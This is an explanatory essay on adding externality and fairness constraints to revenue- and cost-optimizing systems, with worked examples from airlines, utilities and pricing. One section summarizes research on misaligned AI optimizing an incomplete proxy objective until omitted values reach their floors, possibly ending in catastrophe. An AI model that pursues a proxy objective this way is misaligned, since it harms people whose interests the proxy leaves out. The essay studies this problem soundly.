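# Building externality and fairness constraints into deployed optimization systems

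## Revenue-maximizing systems and the harms they leave out

Airlines, hotels, ride-hailing companies and electricity utilities leave many routine decisions to optimization software. The software sets a price, accepts or refuses a booking, picks a driver for a trip or chooses which power plants run. It searches for the option that maximizes or minimizes some quantity, called the objective, which is usually revenue for an airline and cost for a utility. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable option has to meet, such as a limit set by the number of seats on the plane. Objective specification means deciding what goes into the objective and the constraints, and how to measure each item.

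A cost that appears in neither the system's objective nor its constraints has no effect on the decision, no matter who bears it. Regulators and the operations researchers who design such systems have tried to include some of these costs, and doing so usually costs the firm money.

### Seats and rooms

Revenue management means setting prices and availability for a fixed, perishable capacity to raise revenue. An unsold seat is worth nothing once the plane has left, and the same is true of a hotel room once the night is over. Carrying one more passenger costs very little, so airlines can pursue revenue as a stand-in for profit, as McGill and van Ryzin explain in *Revenue Management* (1999), a survey of forty years of research.

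Holiday travellers tend to book early and want a low fare, while business travellers book late and will pay more. If an airline sells every seat to early bookers, it has none left for the late ones, but if it holds back too many, it flies with empty seats. In 1972 Littlewood, an analyst at the British airline BOAC, proposed that an airline with two fares should accept a discount booking as long as it brings in more than the expected revenue from keeping the seat for a later full-fare customer. That expected revenue is the full fare multiplied by the chance that enough full-fare customers turn up to need the seat.

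In an example from Seoul National University teaching slides, a flight from Philadelphia to Boston has 60 seats, a high fare of $400 and a low fare of $100. Low-fare customers are plentiful and book first. The number of high-fare customers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent arrivals, with a mean of 10. The chance of at least 12 high-fare customers is 30.3%, so holding a twelfth seat for them has an expected value of about $121, more than the $100 low fare. For a thirteenth seat, the chance drops to 20.8% and the value to $83. The airline should therefore hold 12 seats and sell the other 48 at the low fare, for an expected revenue of roughly $8,590, compared with $6,000 if it sold every seat at the low fare.

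On average, two or three of the held seats are empty at departure, although the airline refused people who would have paid $100 for them. The calculation counts each of those people only as $100 in lost revenue. The slides also apply the method to a hotel with 118 rooms, where holding 24 of them for guests paying $225 instead of $159 raises expected revenue from $18,762 to $20,166.

The problem is harder in real systems because a seat sold on one flight can displace a passenger who wanted a longer trip with connections. The general rule is to accept a booking only if the fare covers the expected revenue it displaces. Large reservation systems were already handling about five thousand transactions a second in the 1990s, too many to value one by one, so the software computes limits in advance and uses them to open or close each fare class.

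American Airlines built the first large system of this kind. After Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, new carriers such as PeopleExpress charged 50% to 70% less than the established ones. In January 1985, American responded by matching or undercutting their fares and using software to limit the discount seats on each departure. PeopleExpress went from a $60 million profit in 1984 to a loss of more than $160 million in 1986. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) attributes this collapse largely to American's system, as did PeopleExpress's chief executive.

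In *Yield Management at American Airlines*, Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow (1992) estimated that yield management had brought American $1.4 billion in benefits over three years, and they expected more than $500 million a year after that. All three worked for the American Airlines unit that developed the models, so this is the company's own estimate, and it counts only the airline's gains. Van Ryzin and Talluri put the industry-wide gain at about 4% to 5% of revenue, roughly the total profit many airlines earn in a good year. On those figures, a limit that costs an airline 1% of revenue would take a fifth to a quarter of its profit in a good year.

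### Rides and electricity

A ride-hailing company's capacity is whichever drivers are online, not a fixed stock of seats. Its software makes two linked decisions about those drivers.

One is dispatch (Uber calls it matching), which determines which driver is offered a trip. Sending the nearest free car to each request works badly when drivers are scarce. Some cars then travel a long way to each pickup, their drivers earn less, some log off, and the shortage gets worse. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that instead considers all the requests in an area together. It weighs overall waiting time, empty travel and the driver's chance of another request after drop-off, so a driver may get a rider who is not the closest.

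The other decision is the fare, which surge pricing raises when requests exceed available drivers. When a concert ends and thousands of people open the app at once, the higher fare leads some riders to wait and draws some drivers toward the venue. Uber presents reliability and efficiency as the aims but does not say how it weighs these considerations, so an outsider cannot tell how many dollars of fare offset a minute of waiting.

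Utilities have a different goal, which is to meet demand at the lowest cost. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so grid operators dispatch power plants roughly in order of running cost, adding plants from the cheapest up until they meet demand. They depart from that order where power lines are full or where they need plants in reserve. A regulated utility is not free to maximize revenue. Usually, a public commission sets its rates to cover approved costs plus an allowed return on invested capital, and the utility must serve everyone in its territory. It uses planning software to find the cheapest way to meet forecast demand. Its shareholders may still prefer building a plant to avoiding one, because the utility can earn a return on the capital it invests.

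### Who bears the cost

Revenue-maximizing systems can harm customers. For example, an airline that sells more tickets than it has seats may leave a ticketed passenger at the gate.

A third-party harm is a harm to someone outside the transaction, such as a pedestrian hit by a ride-hailing car on its way to a pickup. An externality is a third-party cost that the decision-maker does not pay. If the ride-hailing company pays for insurance that fully compensates the pedestrian, the injury is still a third-party harm but no longer an externality. Soot from a coal plant is the textbook externality because households downwind bear the illness and, unless the law intervenes, the utility pays nothing for it. Ride-hailing drivers are parties to the trip, so their unpaid waiting is not an externality under this definition, though it may well harm them.

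Fairness concerns how a system distributes benefits and burdens among people, regardless of the total. A price fairness constraint limits how much prices can differ between groups. A hotel that quoted older guests $225 and younger guests $159 for the same room would violate a strict limit even if every guest paid willingly. People's intuitions about price differences are not very consistent. Van Ryzin and Talluri observe that customers love the low fares that revenue management makes possible but resent paying far more than the person in the next seat.

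### Why better optimization can make things worse

Suppose a coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and a cleaner gas plant costs $31. An operator with rough estimates of both costs will sometimes run one first and sometimes the other. Software with exact figures will run the coal plant first every hour, which saves a dollar per megawatt-hour but produces more soot. This happens even though the figures are correct and the software works as designed, because its objective includes cost but not soot. If gas cost $29, the same software would run the gas plant first and reduce soot. Better optimization can therefore increase an omitted harm or reduce it, and the next question is what makes an increase likely.

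*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented at NeurIPS 2020) models a world with L attributes, all of which a human wants more of. A harm can be included by reversing it, for example by counting clean air instead of soot. The human's true utility U rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, C ≤ 0, limits what is feasible, and C also rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human can name only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and gives a machine a proxy utility that depends on those alone. The machine then raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows, and nobody changes the proxy during the process.

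The paper's first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have converged.

The second theorem gives the condition under which ending at the floor is intolerable. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below that level, provided that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough, if and only if the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Compact means roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns are enough to make the set compact, if each further unit of an attribute adds less and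 less utility for the resources it takes up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy. True utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

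Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for AI systems far more capable than booking software. Under their conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and capability limited to the right level produces valuable results. In both models, optimization can help at moderate levels before it does damage.

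### When the conclusion fails

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. It has two attributes, x and y, which can be read here as revenue and customer welfare. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximizes only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If the world began at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it began at (2, 2), utility rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, even though customer welfare falls from 2 to zero, the lowest value the model allows.

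The second theorem does not contradict this, because it guarantees a loss only when floors are low enough, and the floor here, zero, is not low enough. The size of the loss depends heavily on where the floors are, and a legal limit on harm in effect raises a floor.

Neth also thinks the compactness condition is too strong, since it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. He prefers a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, fully optimizing the proxy leaves the world worse off than it started. Actual Balance is easier to apply to an airline, because one only has to ask whether passengers now get something whose loss no amount of extra revenue would make up for. These results concern the long run,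 however, and don't give a rate at which the harm arrives. One concern in the NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) was whether the theorems apply to current real-world settings.

Another line of work drops the resource constraint and treats the gap between goal and measure as random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), named after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, examines how well the goal is met among options with higher and higher measured scores. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), harder optimization stays useful if very high scores mostly reflect very good outcomes, but becomes useless and can then turn harmful if they mostly reflect large errors in the measure.

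The most commercially important exception is a harm that also drives customers away. The first theorem assumes that lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for a named one. An airline that treats passengers so badly that they switch to a rival frees no resources, because its revenue falls along with their welfare. Maximizing revenue in such cases gives passengers some protection, since the airline stops taking from them once the next dollar taken would lose it a dollar in bookings. McGill and van Ryzin list goodwill costs among the factors that complicate valuing a booking.

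That protection works only if customers notice the harm, can fly with another airline, and their lost bookings show up in the figures the software uses. It doesn't cover people who aren't customers, such as those who breathe the soot from a power plant. A customer's departure can even remove the harm from the calculation. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that predicts a dissatisfied user will disengage. The assistant's task ends at that point, so its objective omits any harm the user suffers afterwards.

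Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that either of two changes to their model restores the gains. If the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy weights the included ones correctly, any rise in the proxy is a rise in true utility. Alternatively, the human can regularly revise the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. This works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the human revises the proxy.

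Neth objects that both remedies may require people to measure the things they left out because measuring them was hard. The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. A utility can meter the sulphur dioxide leaving a smokestack, and an airline can count the passengers it turns away at the gate. The traveller who found the $100 fare closed and stayed at home is harder to count, because booking records don't show demand for a fare after the airline closes it.

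## Constraints, penalties and what they cost

A utility that can meter its emissions must still decide how its software will use the measurement. It can cap emissions, charge for every ton, or do both, and the choice matters most when fuel prices change. In the formulas below, x is an option open to the system, such as a schedule for its power plants, C(x) is the cost of that option, and H(x) is the harm it does. For a firm that maximizes revenue, C(x) is the revenue it gives up.

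### Five ways to write a limit

A hard constraint is a limit that the system may not break, whatever the cost:

minimize C(x) subject to H(x) ≤ L

The modeller needs a way to measure harm and a level L, but doesn't have to put a money value on the harm. The drawback is that sometimes no option meets the limit. If the cleanest possible schedule emits 40 tons, the software can't find a solution under a limit of 35, and a person has to decide which requirement to relax.

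A penalty is a charge inside the objective for each unit of harm:

minimize C(x) + p·H(x)

A penalty on emissions requires a price p, in dollars per ton, but no set emissions level. The software cuts emissions as long as removing another ton costs less than p. It produces the same schedule whether the charge is a real payment or only a number in the calculation.

A soft constraint is a limit that the system may break by paying a set penalty:

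minimize C(x) + w·s subject to H(x) ≤ L + s and s ≥ 0

Here s is the excess over the limit and w is the penalty per unit of excess, so the modeller must set both the limit and w. If w is high enough, the software respects the limit whenever it can, exactly as with a hard constraint, and it still returns an answer when it can't. Power markets price some of their limits this way. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* also describes a popular variant that penalizes the square of the excess. A very small excess then adds almost no penalty, so the system exceeds the limit slightly whenever doing so improves the rest of the objective.

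Sometimes the harm depends on things nobody knows at the time of the decision, such as the weather. A chance constraint limits the probability of too much harm:

minimize C(x) subject to P(H(x, ξ) ≤ L) ≥ 1 − α

The symbol ξ stands for the unknowns, and α is the accepted risk of a breach, perhaps 5%. This form needs far more information than the others, because the modeller has to know how likely each level of harm is under every option. Charnes and Cooper's original method, which *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach* (2025) sets out, assumes that the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution with known averages and covariances. The review *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021) focuses on two approaches for cases where the distribution is not fully specified. One is to draw a sample of cases and require the limit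 to hold in nearly all of them. The other is to require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution within a plausible range. Even checking whether a single option meets the requirement can be computationally hard, according to *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach* (2026). A chance constraint also limits only how often breaches happen, so it treats a breach of one ton the same as a breach of a thousand.

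The last form gives one goal strict priority over another. The software first finds H*, the lowest harm that any option can achieve, and then solves:

minimize C(x) subject to H(x) = H*

The modeller supplies only the order of the goals, without setting a permitted level of harm or a price on it. This ordering is still an extreme judgement, because it ranks avoiding the last gram of soot above any sum of money. Cost only decides between options that are exactly tied on harm. Modellers often allow a small tolerance above H*, which turns the rule back into a hard constraint.

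### Two power plants

Suppose a utility has to supply 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour and has two plants, each able to supply all of it. Plant A costs $20 per MWh and emits 1 ton of pollution per MWh. Plant B costs $50 and emits 0.4 tons. With no limit on emissions, the utility runs only Plant A, which costs $2,000 and emits 100 tons.

Now a regulator caps emissions at 70 tons. Each MWh that the utility moves from A to B removes 0.6 tons, so it has to move 50 MWh. The two plants then split the output evenly, and the cost rises to $3,500. The cap is a binding constraint, meaning the software would choose differently without it. If the regulator raised the cap to 71 tons, the utility could move 1.67 MWh back to plant A and save $30 on each, or $50 in all. That $50 is the shadow price of the cap, the saving from loosening it by one unit.

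A penalty of $49 per ton brings the cost of plant A to $69 per MWh and that of plant B to $69.60, so A still runs alone. At $51 the costs are $71 and $70.40, and the software moves all generation to B, which cuts emissions to 40 tons and raises the generating cost to $5,000. At exactly $50 the plants tie and the software could return any split, so no penalty reliably produces the even split, which emits 70 tons.

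Then the price of gas rises, and plant B's cost goes up to $65 per MWh. The shadow price of the cap rises to $75, because each MWh moved back to A now saves $45. The $51 penalty no longer reduces emissions, while the cap still holds, at a generating cost of $4,250. The table compares these rules with two others, a soft cap and strict priority for low emissions. Its dollar figures are generating costs and exclude any penalty.

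| Rule | Plant B at $50 | Plant B at $65 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 tons, $2,000 | 100 tons, $2,000 |
| Cap of 70 tons | 70 tons, $3,500 | 70 tons, $4,250 |
| Penalty of $49 per ton | 100 tons, $2,000 | 100 tons, $2,000 |
| Penalty of $51 per ton | 40 tons, $5,000 | 100 tons, $2,000 |
| Soft cap of 70 tons, $60 per excess ton | 70 tons, $3,500 | 100 tons, $2,000 |
| Lowest emissions first | 40 tons, $5,000 | 40 tons, $6,500 |

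The soft cap has the same effect as a hard one until plant B becomes expensive. Complying would then cost an extra $2,250, while exceeding the cap by 30 tons would cost $1,800 in charges, so the software exceeds it. A charge of $10 times the square of the excess would let emissions rise more gradually, to 72.5 tons when B costs $50 and 73.75 tons when it costs $65.

A chance constraint is sensitive to the assumed probabilities. Suppose the coal varies, and A's emissions per MWh follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 ton and a standard deviation of 0.1. To stay under 70 tons in 95% of hours, the utility can generate only about 39 MWh from A, at a total cost of about $3,820. If the true standard deviation is 0.2, the same schedule exceeds the cap in about one hour in five instead of one in twenty.

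### Choosing between a cap and a penalty

The jump from 100 tons to 40 comes partly from having only two plants. A utility with fifty plants would see many small jumps, and a carefully chosen penalty could get it close to 70 tons. The planners would still have to find that penalty, and find it again whenever costs changed.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same difficulty in training neural networks, where engineers commonly add a requirement to the objective with a fixed weight. If the objective and the constraints are convex (roughly, each further unit of improvement requires giving up at least as much as the last), then for some weight the constrained solution is also an optimal solution of the penalized problem. Without convexity there may be no such weight. Their example is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at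 or below a limit ε between 0 and 1, which has the solution arcsin(ε). The penalized version gives π/2 for any weight below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for any weight above 1, which satisfies the limit but makes cos(x) larger than necessary.

They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, but each attempt means training the model again.

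Their alternative adjusts the weight automatically, raising it while the system is over the limit and lowering it while the system is under. On the same classifier, this method reached the target with 15 of the 20 settings they tried. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement.

The utility could do the same by raising its penalty 10 cents for every ton over the cap in the past hour and lowering it 10 cents for every ton under. With plant B at $50, the penalty would end up alternating between a value above $50 and one below it. Emissions would alternate between 100 tons and 40, which averages 70. That would satisfy a cap on the daily average but not an hourly one. If B's cost rose to $65, the utility would run A alone for eight to ten hours before the penalty caught up. Ramirez and colleagues also find that simple versions of the method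 can swing without settling, and they add damping to prevent it.

Their other argument is about accountability. Outsiders can check a cap, and anyone who raises it from 70 tons to 80 has visibly relaxed the requirement. In the two-plant example, lowering the penalty from $51 to $49 relaxes the requirement much more, but can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty may describe the problem better where no clear threshold exists, or where the harm is only something to discourage. They also warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it in use.

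### The shadow price as a measure of temptation

Iancu (2025) introduces the idea behind shadow prices in his Stanford lecture notes, *Lectures 4-6*, by asking how much, at most, one should pay for a little more of a limited resource. For the utility, the resource is permission to pollute. If every hour of the year is like the one in the two-plant example, raising the hourly allowance by one ton is worth $438,000 a year when plant B costs $50 and $657,000 when it costs $65.

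The utility stands to gain that money by getting the limit loosened. It could lobby for a cap of 71 tons, obtain an exemption, or redefine which emissions count. A meter that reads one ton too low is worth exactly as much to the utility as a cap that is one ton higher. If the shadow price is zero, the utility has nothing to gain from a looser cap because the current one isn't changing anything.

A utility's incentive to resist a cap changes with market prices, even if the cap stays the same. A regulator who sets the cap while plant B costs $50 may think the utility has accepted it, then face much stronger resistance when gas prices rise. The regulator could estimate that resistance in advance by running the model with different fuel prices.

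A shadow price holds only over a certain range. In the example, it is $50 for any cap between 40 and 100 tons and zero above that. With many plants, it would usually rise in steps as the cap tightened. A shadow price also leaves out costs that the model already includes, as *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* explains. If the utility already paid $10 per ton for permits and the model counted that in each plant's cost, the shadow price would be $40. The utility would gain $40 from an extra ton of allowance after buying the permit, so the full value of being allowed to emit that ton would still be $50.

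A penalty that leads to bad decisions can still give a good estimate of what a cap would cost. Iancu derives a lower bound by relaxing a constraint and charging for it instead. In the two-plant case, this means minimizing cost plus penalty, then subtracting the penalty on the permitted 70 tons. At $49 per ton this gives $6,900 − $3,430 = $3,470. At $51 it gives $7,040 − $3,570, which is also $3,470. The true cost of meeting the cap is $3,500, which a $50 penalty gives exactly. Both estimates are within 1% of the true cost, although the $49 penalty leads to 100 tons of emissions and the $51 penalty to 40.

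### When the regulator doesn't know the costs

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows both plants' costs. If it does, and those costs rise smoothly, a cap and a price are equivalent, because for every cap there is a price at which a profit-maximizing firm would choose the same emissions. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which is better if the regulator must set the cap or the price first and the firm then responds to costs that only it knows.

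Let q be the tons of pollution that the firm removes. The expected advantage of a price over a cap, in dollars, is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Marginal cost is the cost of removing one more ton, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about it. C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as the firm removes more. B″ is how fast the benefit of removing one more ton changes, and it is negative because each further ton removed does less good. A price is better than a cap when C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″, and a cap is better when C″ is smaller.

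For example, suppose marginal cost starts at $30 and rises by $2 with each ton removed, but the whole schedule is equally likely to turn out $20 higher or $20 lower. The marginal benefit starts at $120 and falls by $1 per ton. The best fixed quantity is 30 tons and the best price is $90. Under the price, the firm removes 20 tons if its costs are high and 40 if they are low, and the expected net benefit is $1,400. Under the fixed quantity, it is $1,350. If the marginal benefit instead starts at $210 and falls by $4 per ton, the best quantity and price stay the same, but the expected net benefit is $2,700 under the fixed quantity and $2,600 under the price.

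The difference comes from how much harm it does to miss the pollution target. If every ton does about the same damage, it is efficient for the firm to remove more when removal is cheap and less when it is expensive. If damage rises steeply past some point, the regulator has to meet the target. Weitzman's example of such a point is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

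Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula, because it hurts both instruments equally unless costs and benefits move together. If removing pollution is most expensive on the days when it does the most good, a price leads the firm to remove less on those days, which strengthens the case for a cap.

The two-plant utility is an extreme case. Its marginal cost is $50 for every ton from the first to the sixtieth, so C″ is zero and a small error about costs sends emissions to one end of the range or the other. Models with a limited number of plants produce cost curves like this, made of straight segments with a few kinks. Weitzman warned about such curves and concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

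Weitzman also found a strong argument for prices. When many firms pollute and their costs are independent, a single price leads the firms with low costs to do most of the cleaning, whereas separate caps force some firms to remove tons that others could remove for less. A regulator can get both advantages by fixing the total and letting firms trade shares of it, a scheme Weitzman credits to J. H. Dales. Weitzman (2019) later showed that the slope rule also holds for one jurisdiction among several whose pollution affects one another, provided their uncertainties are independent.

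All this assumes that the chosen number stays in place for a while. If the regulator could change the price continuously and firms responded at once, the choice of instrument would matter little. Weitzman observed that an executive agency setting prices would be more flexible than a legislature setting quantities, but might be more vulnerable to special interests. Hepburn (2006), in *Regulating by prices, quantities or both*, treats the trade-off between flexibility and credible commitment as one of the main grounds for choosing among prices, quantities and hybrids of the two. A soft cap is one such hybrid.

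### The price of fairness

Fairness limits change who gains as well as how much there is to gain. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) begins with air traffic control. Delays added an estimated $10 billion to US passenger airlines' direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. Researchers had designed schedules that would cut the total cost substantially, but most of these proposals went unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out.

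Their paper defines the price of fairness as the share of total benefit that a fair rule gives up:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair rule) / largest possible total

Max-min fairness and proportional fairness are two rules for dividing benefits. Max-min fairness gives strict priority to the worst-off party, then to the next worst off, and so on, measuring each party's benefit as a fraction of the most it could get. Proportional fairness picks the allocation where any change would make the parties' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. A limit on price differences between groups of customers is a separate kind of constraint.

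For n parties, the price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, and the price of max-min fairness is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². These limits are 8.6% and 11.1% for two parties and 30.6% and 44.4% for five, and both approach 100% as the number of parties grows. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) later lowered the two-party limit for proportional fairness to 6.7%.

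The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the set of achievable benefits is convex and compact, so any compromise between two possible allocations is also possible. The second is that each party could get the same maximum benefit if the decision-maker favoured it alone.

An example with two parties reaches the 11.1% limit. Each party can get a benefit of at most 1, and half of party 1's benefit plus all of party 2's can't exceed 1. The largest total is 1.5, with 1 for party 1 and 0.5 for party 2. Max-min fairness gives each party two-thirds, for a total of 1.33. Proportional fairness keeps the allocation with the largest total, because moving to equal shares would cut party 1's benefit by a third and raise party 2's by only a third. So in the same situation, one reasonable definition of fairness lowers the total by 11.1% and another doesn't lower it at all.

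The guarantee does not hold without convexity. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a resource that is worth 1 to whichever party gets all of it but almost nothing to either if they split it. If each half is worth 0.05, splitting the resource equally loses 90% of the benefit. A lottery that gives each party an even chance of the whole would avoid this loss, but it is a fair solution only if people accept equal chances as fair when the outcomes are so unequal.

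### Small in the model, large in the firm

A fairness rule can reduce the total across both parties by at most 11.1%, but a single firm could lose a larger share of what it had. In the example that reaches this limit, party 1 loses a third. If party 1 is the firm, its managers will care about that loss more than the change in the total.

The assumption of equal maximums also fits business poorly. Cao and colleagues note that it is harmless when benefits only express preferences, because the analyst can rescale them, but not when they are sums of money. They find that the worst-case loss is greatest when one party has a large stake and all the others have very small ones. Suppose a firm would earn $100 from all of a resource and a customer would gain $1 from it, in proportion to the share each receives. Max-min fairness gives each of them half the resource, and the total falls from $100 to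 $50.50, a loss of almost 50%.

Where profit margins are as thin as an airline's, even a small loss of revenue takes a large share of the profit.

A limit can benefit society and still be expensive for the firm. If each ton of pollution from the two plants does $60 of damage, the 70-ton cap prevents $1,800 of damage at a cost of $1,500, for a net gain of $300. But the utility's generating costs rise by 75%, and the $1,800 benefit goes to people who live downwind.

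## Fairness limits between groups of customers

A seller that knows how much each group of customers will pay can charge each group a different price, and will do so whenever that raises profit. This can hurt a protected group even if nobody at the firm wishes it harm. *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) cites research in which Black and Latino borrowers paid more for mortgages than other borrowers of similar risk, including at lenders that price by algorithm. In another case, a test-preparation company charged Asian Americans higher prices. People may accept a high price because they have few lenders nearby or don't know what competitors charge, and pricing software can't distinguish these reasons from wanting the product more.

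A rule that treats groups equally has to specify what should be equal. Cohen and colleagues compare four possibilities in a model with one seller, one product and two groups. A customer's valuation is the most they would pay. The seller knows how valuations vary within each group and has enough stock for everyone.

### Four things to equalize

Price fairness limits the difference between the two prices. Demand fairness limits the difference in the share of each group that buys, which may matter more to a college that wants students from every background. Surplus fairness compares the average gain in each group, where a buyer gains their valuation minus the price and a non-buyer gains nothing. No-purchase valuation fairness compares the average amount that non-buyers in each group would have paid. A group whose non-buyers would have paid $900 has lost more than one whose non-buyers would have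 paid $100.

Suppose the product costs nothing to supply and the two groups are the same size. Valuations range evenly from $0 to $1 in group 1 and from $0 to $2 in group 2, so the share that buys at price p is 1 − p in group 1 and 1 − p/2 in group 2. With no fairness limit, the seller charges group 1 $0.50 and group 2 $1.00. Half of each group buys, so these prices satisfy demand fairness. They fail the other three tests because price, average surplus and the average valuation of non-buyers are all twice as high in group 2. Average surplus is $0.125 in group 1 and $0.25 in group 2, and non-buyers would have paid an average of $0.25 in group 1 and $0.50 in group 2.

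Cohen and colleagues prove that no prices can satisfy all four definitions perfectly if the groups' average valuations differ. The proof splits a group's average valuation into parts:

average valuation = (share not buying × their average valuation) + average surplus + (price × share buying)

If the groups matched on all four measures, the right-hand side would be the same for both, so their average valuations would be too. Even two of the definitions are hard to satisfy at once. When valuations are spread evenly from zero, as in the example, the only two that can hold together are price fairness and no-purchase valuation fairness. When valuations follow an exponential distribution, no two can hold together unless the product is free.

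In the model, a number α between 0 and 1 sets how strict the limit is. At α = 0.5 the seller must halve the price gap it would have chosen without the rule, and at α = 1 it must close the gap. An inspector would struggle to enforce this, because once the rule applies nobody sees the prices the seller would otherwise have charged. The seller could get a looser limit by exaggerating the gap between those prices. A limit in dollars, such as a maximum difference of $0.25, is easier to check.

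### Narrowing the price gap

The table shows what happens in the example when a rule halves or closes the price gap. Total welfare is profit plus the surplus of both groups, and each group counts as one customer.

| Rule | Price, group 1 | Price, group 2 | Profit | Surplus, group 1 | Surplus, group 2 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.750 | $0.125 | $0.250 | $1.125 |
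| Gap halved | $0.58 | $0.83 | $0.729 | $0.087 | $0.340 | $1.156 |
| One price | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.667 | $0.056 | $0.444 | $1.167 |

Halving the gap costs the seller 2.8% of its profit, and closing it costs 11.1%. The 11.1% bound on the price of max-min fairness matches this figure only by coincidence, since it concerns everyone's total benefit. The loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap because profit barely changes when a price moves slightly away from the level that maximizes profit. The shadow price of the limit therefore starts at zero and rises as the limit tightens.

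The seller and group 1 both lose from the change. Group 1's price rises by a third, and its surplus falls by more than half. If group 1 is the poorer group, the rule against price differences has made poorer customers worse off.

Total welfare still rises because the seller makes the same number of sales at one price as at two, but some go to people who value the product more. The sixth of group 1 who stop buying value it at $0.58 on average, while the sixth of group 2 who start buying value it at $0.83 on average.

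The result changes if group 2's valuations run up to $4, so that its demand is 1 − p/4. With no limit, the seller charges $0.50 and $2.00, and total welfare is $1.875. If it must set one price, it can earn $0.80 by charging $0.80 and selling to both groups, or $1.00 by charging $2.00 and selling only to group 2. It therefore charges $2.00, which prices out group 1 and leaves group 2 paying what it paid before. The rule benefits no one, and total welfare falls to $1.50.

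A weaker limit would have helped. If the seller must close 74% of the gap, it charges $0.72 and $1.11, and total welfare rises to $2.08. If it must close 75%, it gives up on group 1 and total welfare drops to $1.50. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for the point at which this happens:

α̃ = √(1 + d₁b₂ / (d₂b₁)) × (b₁ − c) / (b₂ − b₁)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the sizes of the groups, b₁ and b₂ are their highest valuations, and c is the cost of supplying one unit. In the $4 example, α̃ is √5/3 (about 0.745). In the $2 example, the formula gives more than 1, so group 1 stays in the market even under a single price. The seller abandons the lower-valuing group sooner if the other group is much larger or values the product much more.

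With two groups, welfare is highest just before that point and lower just after it than it was without the rule. A regulator would need good estimates of demand to know how close a rule is to that point, and usually only the seller has them. With three or more groups, the seller may drop one and total welfare may still be higher than it was without the rule.

### Equal demand and equal surplus

For a given number of sales, total welfare is highest when the product goes to the people who value it most, which happens when everyone faces the same price. Price fairness brings the two groups' prices closer together. Demand fairness and surplus fairness usually move them further apart, and Cohen and colleagues find that both lower total welfare when demand is linear.

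For example, suppose valuations again range up to $1 in group 1 and $2 in group 2, but each unit costs $0.40 to supply. The seller's preferred prices are $0.70 and $1.20, at which 30% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 buy. To equalize those shares, the seller cuts group 1's price to $0.63 and raises group 2's to $1.27, so that about 37% of each group buys. People in group 2 who value the product at $1.25 no longer buy it, people in group 1 who value it at $0.65 now do, and total welfare falls from $0.615 to $0.605.

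Group 1's surplus rises by about half, though. A dollar adds the same amount to total welfare whoever receives it, and a college or a clinic may reasonably accept a loss of under 2% in exchange for equal access. Surplus fairness also lowers the price for the group that values the product less and raises it for the other.

No-purchase valuation fairness does best on total welfare, which always rises as the rule gets stricter if demand is linear. If valuations are spread evenly from zero, the average non-buyer values the product at half its price, so the rule is the same as a limit on the price gap until the seller would prefer to abandon a group. In the $4 example, charging everyone $2.00 leaves non-buyers with an average valuation of $0.50 in group 1 and $1.00 in group 2, which breaks the rule. Raising group 1's price further wouldn't change its average, because nobody in that group is buying.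 The seller's best permitted choice is to charge everyone $0.80, which brings total welfare to $2.10 and cuts its profit by 36%. With other numbers, the seller may still drop the group with lower valuations.

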